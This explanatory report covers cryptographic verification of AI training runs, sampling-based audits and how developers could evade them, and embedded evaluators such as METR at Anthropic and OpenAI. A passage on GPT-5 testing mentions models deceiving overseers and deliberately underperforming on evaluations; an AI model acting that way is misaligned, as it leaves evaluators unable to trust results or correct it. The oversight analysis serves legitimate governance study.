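| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | A training check on 512 fragments of text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, plus the commitment |
| *Sable* (2026) | One use of a model, exact to the last bit | 64 layers | About 92 seconds in one test |

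The newer times leave out some work. In *zkLLMPoT*, the commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model. *Sable* needed 1,530 seconds for its first proof, mostly for one-time software preparation. It has no zero-knowledge mode yet, so it can prove that an answer is correct but can't guarantee that the proof hides the weights.

A developer can save time by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion weights and about 2 seconds to check the proof. The paper's lighter method commits to all the intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds, but each proof reveals a few of the weights.

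A large training run may have 100,000 steps, each processing millions of fragments of text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

Rounding is a problem here, as it is for recomputation. The two sides of the matrix check would round differently, so the check would reject honest work. To avoid this, most earlier systems converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. Their proofs therefore cover a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that acceptable for a model's answers but not for training, where an auditor wants to know what the chips did.

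### A design for proving a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only small, random parts of a run. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer writes a private specification of one training step, covering the model's layers, the number formats, the order of the data and the way the chips share the work. It publishes a commitment to the specification, the data and the starting weights.
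2. An auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the specification to code that really runs.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines.
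4. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor randomly chooses a step, a result within it and some of the numbers in that result.
5. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the work on its own chips and feeds the numbers into a public checking program. The program produces a proof that they match the commitments and follow correctly from one another.

The auditor receives only the proof but could also infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The main advantage is that the specification, the weights and the data never leave the developer's machines, so the two sides would not need a trusted cluster. The auditor would have to trust the mathematics, the checking program and the taps.

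To prove the arithmetic the chips actually do, the program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks that the chips followed the rounding rules. This takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition. The matrix shortcut doesn't work when results are rounded, so the program checks a random sample of 4,605 numbers from each large matrix multiplication. By the same formula as for recomputation, if 1 percent of a multiplication's numbers are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10^20. The chance is 1 percent if 0.1 percent are false, and 63 percent if 0.01 percent are false.

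Even with sampling, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times their assumed training budget of $100 million. They suggest a mixture of 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and 10 complete steps, for about $326,000. If 10 of the 100,000 steps were false, the 10 complete proofs would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including one. The auditor would therefore depend mainly on the smaller checks, any one of which might not include a false operation.

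A limit on total computing is much easier to check. Each proof can add the operations in its step to a running total and show that the total is still below the limit. To exceed the limit secretly, a developer might train on more data than it declared. If it used *a* times the declared amount, a random step would contain declared data with probability *1/a*, so:

*chance of detection after Q checks = 1 − (1/a)^Q*

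Seven checks would catch a doubling of the data with 99 percent probability, and 49 would do the same for a 10 percent increase. The taps would also reveal extra training steps, because the machines exchange data at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit like this would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### How much of the estimate is measured

The proposal's headline figures for the 405-billion-weight model combine one measurement with several estimates:

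| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2 percent of training cost | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5 percent | Estimated, assuming faster software than the researchers had |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | 81 terabytes | Calculated as 100 copies of 810 gigabytes |
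| Total added to training cost | About 2 to 10 percent | Sum of the rows above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The measured overhead grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 percent for texts of about 2,000 fragments to 8.2 percent for about 8,000. Longer texts could push the total above 10 percent. The measurements also left out a common technique in which the chips inside one machine share the work of a single layer. In separate tests, making the communication between those chips repeatable reduced its speed by at least 64 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a custom program could remove most of this slowdown, but nobody has written it yet. For the largest models, 2 to 10 percent is therefore an optimistic range.

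That range also measures something different from the earlier 500,000-fold estimate, which was for a developer proving the training computation itself. The new range mostly covers the work of keeping good records, with proofs for a small sample. The researchers calculate that checking samples instead of every number cuts the work of proving a step roughly 100,000-fold. But the auditor then gets a probability of catching cheating instead of a proof of the whole run. Like recomputation, sampling is better suited to checking a computing limit than to finding a few forbidden steps.

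The design does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment of text
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers
- training spread across several data centres
- traffic between chips inside the same machine

These are serious gaps, because developers increasingly depend on the first three. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues started with the simplest kind of training and expect to add the rest without a redesign. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is how to prove the part of each training step that calculates changes to the weights. When they wrote, nobody had done this in the chips' own arithmetic for a full language model, and their first target is a model with just a million weights. If it turned out to be impossible, they would have to rethink the design.

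Chips occasionally corrupt a number without warning, and the researchers expect about 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so a developer could try to disguise cheating as accidental errors.

The 36 months would start in June 2026 and depend on coordinated progress on these problems. That is still faster than designing special verification chips, which the researchers expect to take six to ten years. Governments wanting to check training sooner would have to use recomputation or confidential computing, with guards to make up for weaknesses in the hardware.

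### Other runs and badly chosen rules

A certificate describes one isolated environment, and Gloria Z points out that the machine's owner could start a second one beside it with a different model and no monitoring. Neither environment could detect the other. Even if only 1 percent of 10,000 chips were hidden, as in the earlier chip-hours example, those 100 chips running at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

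Zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap. A developer could prove every step of a declared run while training another model in a building without taps, so inspectors would still need the chip accounts.

Neither technology can make up for a badly chosen rule. The June 2026 design could prove that a public filter flagged less than an agreed share of the training data. But a developer could test the filter beforehand and keep only those dangerous texts that it missed, and the proof would still be valid. Similarly, a certificate can show that Gemini answered a particular set of questions, but not that they were the right ones to ask. A model trained within a computing limit could also be dangerous if its developer had found a more efficient training method.

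Commitments can partly make up for bad filters. If inspectors later build a better filter, they can ask the developer to run it on the data from an old training run, and the commitment will show whether the data are the originals. This works only if the developer has kept the data and the agreement allows inspectors to apply new tests to old runs.

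## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Inspectors can use certificates and proofs only to answer questions specified in advance. In 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them and look for problems that nobody had specified. Secure enclaves for testing do little to protect trade secrets in this work, because an evaluator who reads about a new training method will remember it afterwards. The companies mostly protect such secrets through contracts and control over what the evaluators publish.

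### From questioning a model to working among its developers

| Access | Secrets it exposes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a released model | Little that a customer could not learn | That the model can do something, or that a safeguard fails |
| Testing an unreleased model and reading its reasoning | How far ahead the company is, and text a rival could train on | Whether the model has a dangerous ability before the public gets it |
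| Reading internal documents | Test results, computing budgets, some methods | Whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims |
| Interviewing staff | Plans and methods that come up in conversation | How the company interprets its data, and where staff disagree |
| Employee-like access | Much of what an employee can see | Whether practice matches policy, and what the company's reports leave out |

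OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the teams tested abilities such as deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. A tester who gets a model to carry out an attack has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have prompted it poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

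METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked at every level in the table. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes while it works on a problem. This text can reveal intentions that are not apparent in the final answer. METR could then disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

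Documents and interviews let an evaluator check the company's argument as well as its model. In a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic later argued, partly from a staff survey, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Reading the documents revealed these weaknesses but did not settle whether the conclusion was true. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own evaluations.

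An evaluator who relies on company documents can miss whatever the company leaves out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with employee-like access can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff directly. An evaluator who hears an employee complain about a skipped test can look for the records. This access also exposes methods unrelated to the evaluator's question, just as walking through a cascade hall shows a nuclear inspector more than the pipes.

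### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR is supposed to examine that information on the public's behalf. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

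Under the previous terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redact any part of it. They worked from a single internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But an evaluator who knows that the company can suppress a review has a reason to write a milder one, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

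The companies gave up this control reluctantly. Two days before the October announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, fearing that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

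The six evaluators work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If their notes stay on that equipment, the arrangement has the same advantage as leaving a flow diagram at a chemical plant. Evaluators' own systems can be targets, as METR (2026) acknowledged after two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It still treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

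### An assessment with most of the key evidence missing

On 5 November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. If AI systems speed up AI research, companies and governments will have less time to notice and fix problems. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

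METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

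The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

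Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the confidential information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

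Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is plausible, because good evidence that research has sped up would show which techniques were working and how well. One of Reuters' sources likewise said that, to judge a model's risk, evaluators need some of the information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

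### What a reader can still conclude

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has sped up since October 2025 | The trend in test scores, including unreleased models | That Anthropic's scores are accurate and complete |
| The pace has roughly doubled | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 | The internal evidence that led METR to favour a figure near 2 |
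| AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the increase | METR's account of its interviews and staff polls | How METR weighed the other explanations |
| No bottleneck is yet preventing further acceleration | METR's statement | The analysis behind it |

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic could not use the redactions to reverse them. But the redactions stopped outsiders from finding mistakes in METR's reasoning. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

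That judgement deserves some weight partly because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

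These disagreements make it unlikely that METR repeats what Anthropic wants to hear. They are weaker evidence that METR interpreted the hidden data correctly. Much of that data had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team was not unanimous.

Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, while treating the factor of 2 as an informed judgement. The fourth conclusion in the table is the hardest to use because it bears most on what happens next and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, a redaction Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator with the same access could also check it. Alternatively, METR could publish a commitment to the unredacted text now, and Anthropic could release the text in a year or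 two, once the methods had lost most of their value, so that readers could judge whether METR had been right.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

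An agreed scope works like the need-to-know rule at the OPCW. A team testing for deception does not need to see how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips, so it has less to leak. But a team with a fixed assignment is less likely to find a problem OpenAI did not expect. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR a better chance of finding such problems, but with a greater risk that Anthropic's methods will leak.

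A delay can, for example, give OpenAI a few weeks to fix a security flaw before attackers can read about it. But if the delay lasts beyond a model's release, customers will learn about a risk only after they have started using the model. A fixed maximum delay would prevent this.

The two companies' redaction terms look similar, and both let the company decide what to remove. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that readers should judge such terms by how much evidence remains after redaction, since a company can use even a right that sounds limited to remove most of it.

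### Public inspectors

The companies offered these arrangements voluntarily and could withdraw them. Governments can compel access, but few have yet given themselves the power.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who examines the company or model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union AI Act, Articles 78 and 92 | In force | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints |
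| American federal testing | Voluntary agreements | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress | Government evaluators inside companies |

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access through the model's ordinary software interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

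Under Article 78, officials may request only the information they strictly need, must protect it against hackers and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential, except in cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately, whereas the IAEA's model agreement forbids passing safeguards information to other states.

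The European power is stronger than anything METR has, because a company that dislikes the evaluators' questions cannot end the arrangement. But the power may cover less of the company's internal work. The Act focuses on models that developers put on the European market, so it is less clear what officials could demand about a model that a company uses only for its own research. METR's most sensitive evidence concerned such internal research.

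The American government has no comparable general power. In 2024 NIST announced agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would let its AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) test major new models before and after release. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives evaluators no legal right to enter.

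The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, it is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on how much the auditors can see and whether they are free to report findings the companies dislike.

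### Choosing the evaluator and settling disputes

AI companies usually choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

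An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

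He is right that METR could not force Anthropic to do anything, so comparing it to bank examiners overstates its power. The charge that METR is too close to AI companies is harder to judge, because most people who understand frontier models well have some connection with the companies that build them. METR's published criticisms also suggest that its social ties have not silenced it.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the organisation received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. This rule addresses an individual evaluator's shares but not the organisation's reliance on donors whose wealth may depend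 on the developer's reputation.

When an evaluator and a company disagree about a redaction, the company decides, but the evaluator can tell the public that something is missing. METR has also tried assessing redactions publicly. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that four protected intellectual property or other commercially sensitive information, and proposed a more accurate label for the fifth. It thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

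That worked because METR mostly agreed with the redactions. In a serious dispute, an evaluator would need somebody else to read the redacted passage and decide. The OPCW has a disputes commission, and companies can challenge the European Commission's fines in the EU's Court of Justice. Private evaluators in the United States have no comparable public forum. A small panel of people who already had access to the company's secrets could settle such disputes, if both sides agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

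### Leaving for a competitor

Reuters reported that companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. This concern applies especially to METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One proposal under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR would also have to keep its two teams from sharing what they knew, including through managers who supervised both.

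The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. This might deter evaluators from copying files, but it would show the company which problems they were pursuing. Staff would probably also speak less freely in interviews.

None of this stops an evaluator from later taking a job with a competitor. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, and federal trade-secret law does not let a court block a new job merely because of what the person knows. Anthropic could sue a former evaluator who used its secrets, but only if it discovered that they had done so.

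Transluce's policy covers present financial interests but not future employers. OPCW secrecy agreements last for five years after an inspector leaves, which may be longer than many AI methods stay valuable. Evaluators could instead pay departing staff to wait six months or a year before joining a developer. This would protect a training method better than a chemical recipe, because training methods go out of date sooner. Government evaluators face a stronger deterrent, since American federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs.

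### When the inspector comes from a rival state

Most of these protections depend on the evaluator and the company being subject to the same courts. Anthropic can enforce a contract against an evaluator in Berkeley, but an official from a rival government would probably have immunity, as OPCW inspectors do, and could leave the country. Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the United States used UN inspections in Iraq for its own eavesdropping, so a signed secrecy agreement would not reassure either country.

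Redaction would also come too late to keep trade secrets from a rival government's inspector. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence before the company decided what to withhold from everybody else. If the inspector came from China, information that "could accelerate other AI developers" would already have reached the government most likely to pass it to those developers. The company would have to hide its methods before the visit, which would turn employee-like access into managed access.

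The choice of evaluator causes a similar problem. China would have little reason to trust METR, an American non-profit, if Anthropic had selected it, even if its work was excellent. Anthropic, in turn, would not let Beijing choose six people to sit in its offices. Letting each side reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA allows states to do, would help keep out known intelligence officers but would not resolve the basic conflict of interest.

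Rival governments would also find it harder to accept an expert's judgement than a measurement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A reader who knows METR's record may accept a judgement such as "about twice as fast" when some of the evidence is hidden, but a government deciding whether its rival has broken a treaty would want something closer to a uranium balance, with a figure its own specialists could check.

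Domestic evaluators could still do part of the work, as Euratom's inspectors do for the IAEA at Georges Besse II. An American evaluator could examine an American company in depth and commit to its records, while a Chinese inspector used a trusted cluster to check selected claims. The Chinese government would then have to trust the American evaluator only on claims the cluster could not test.
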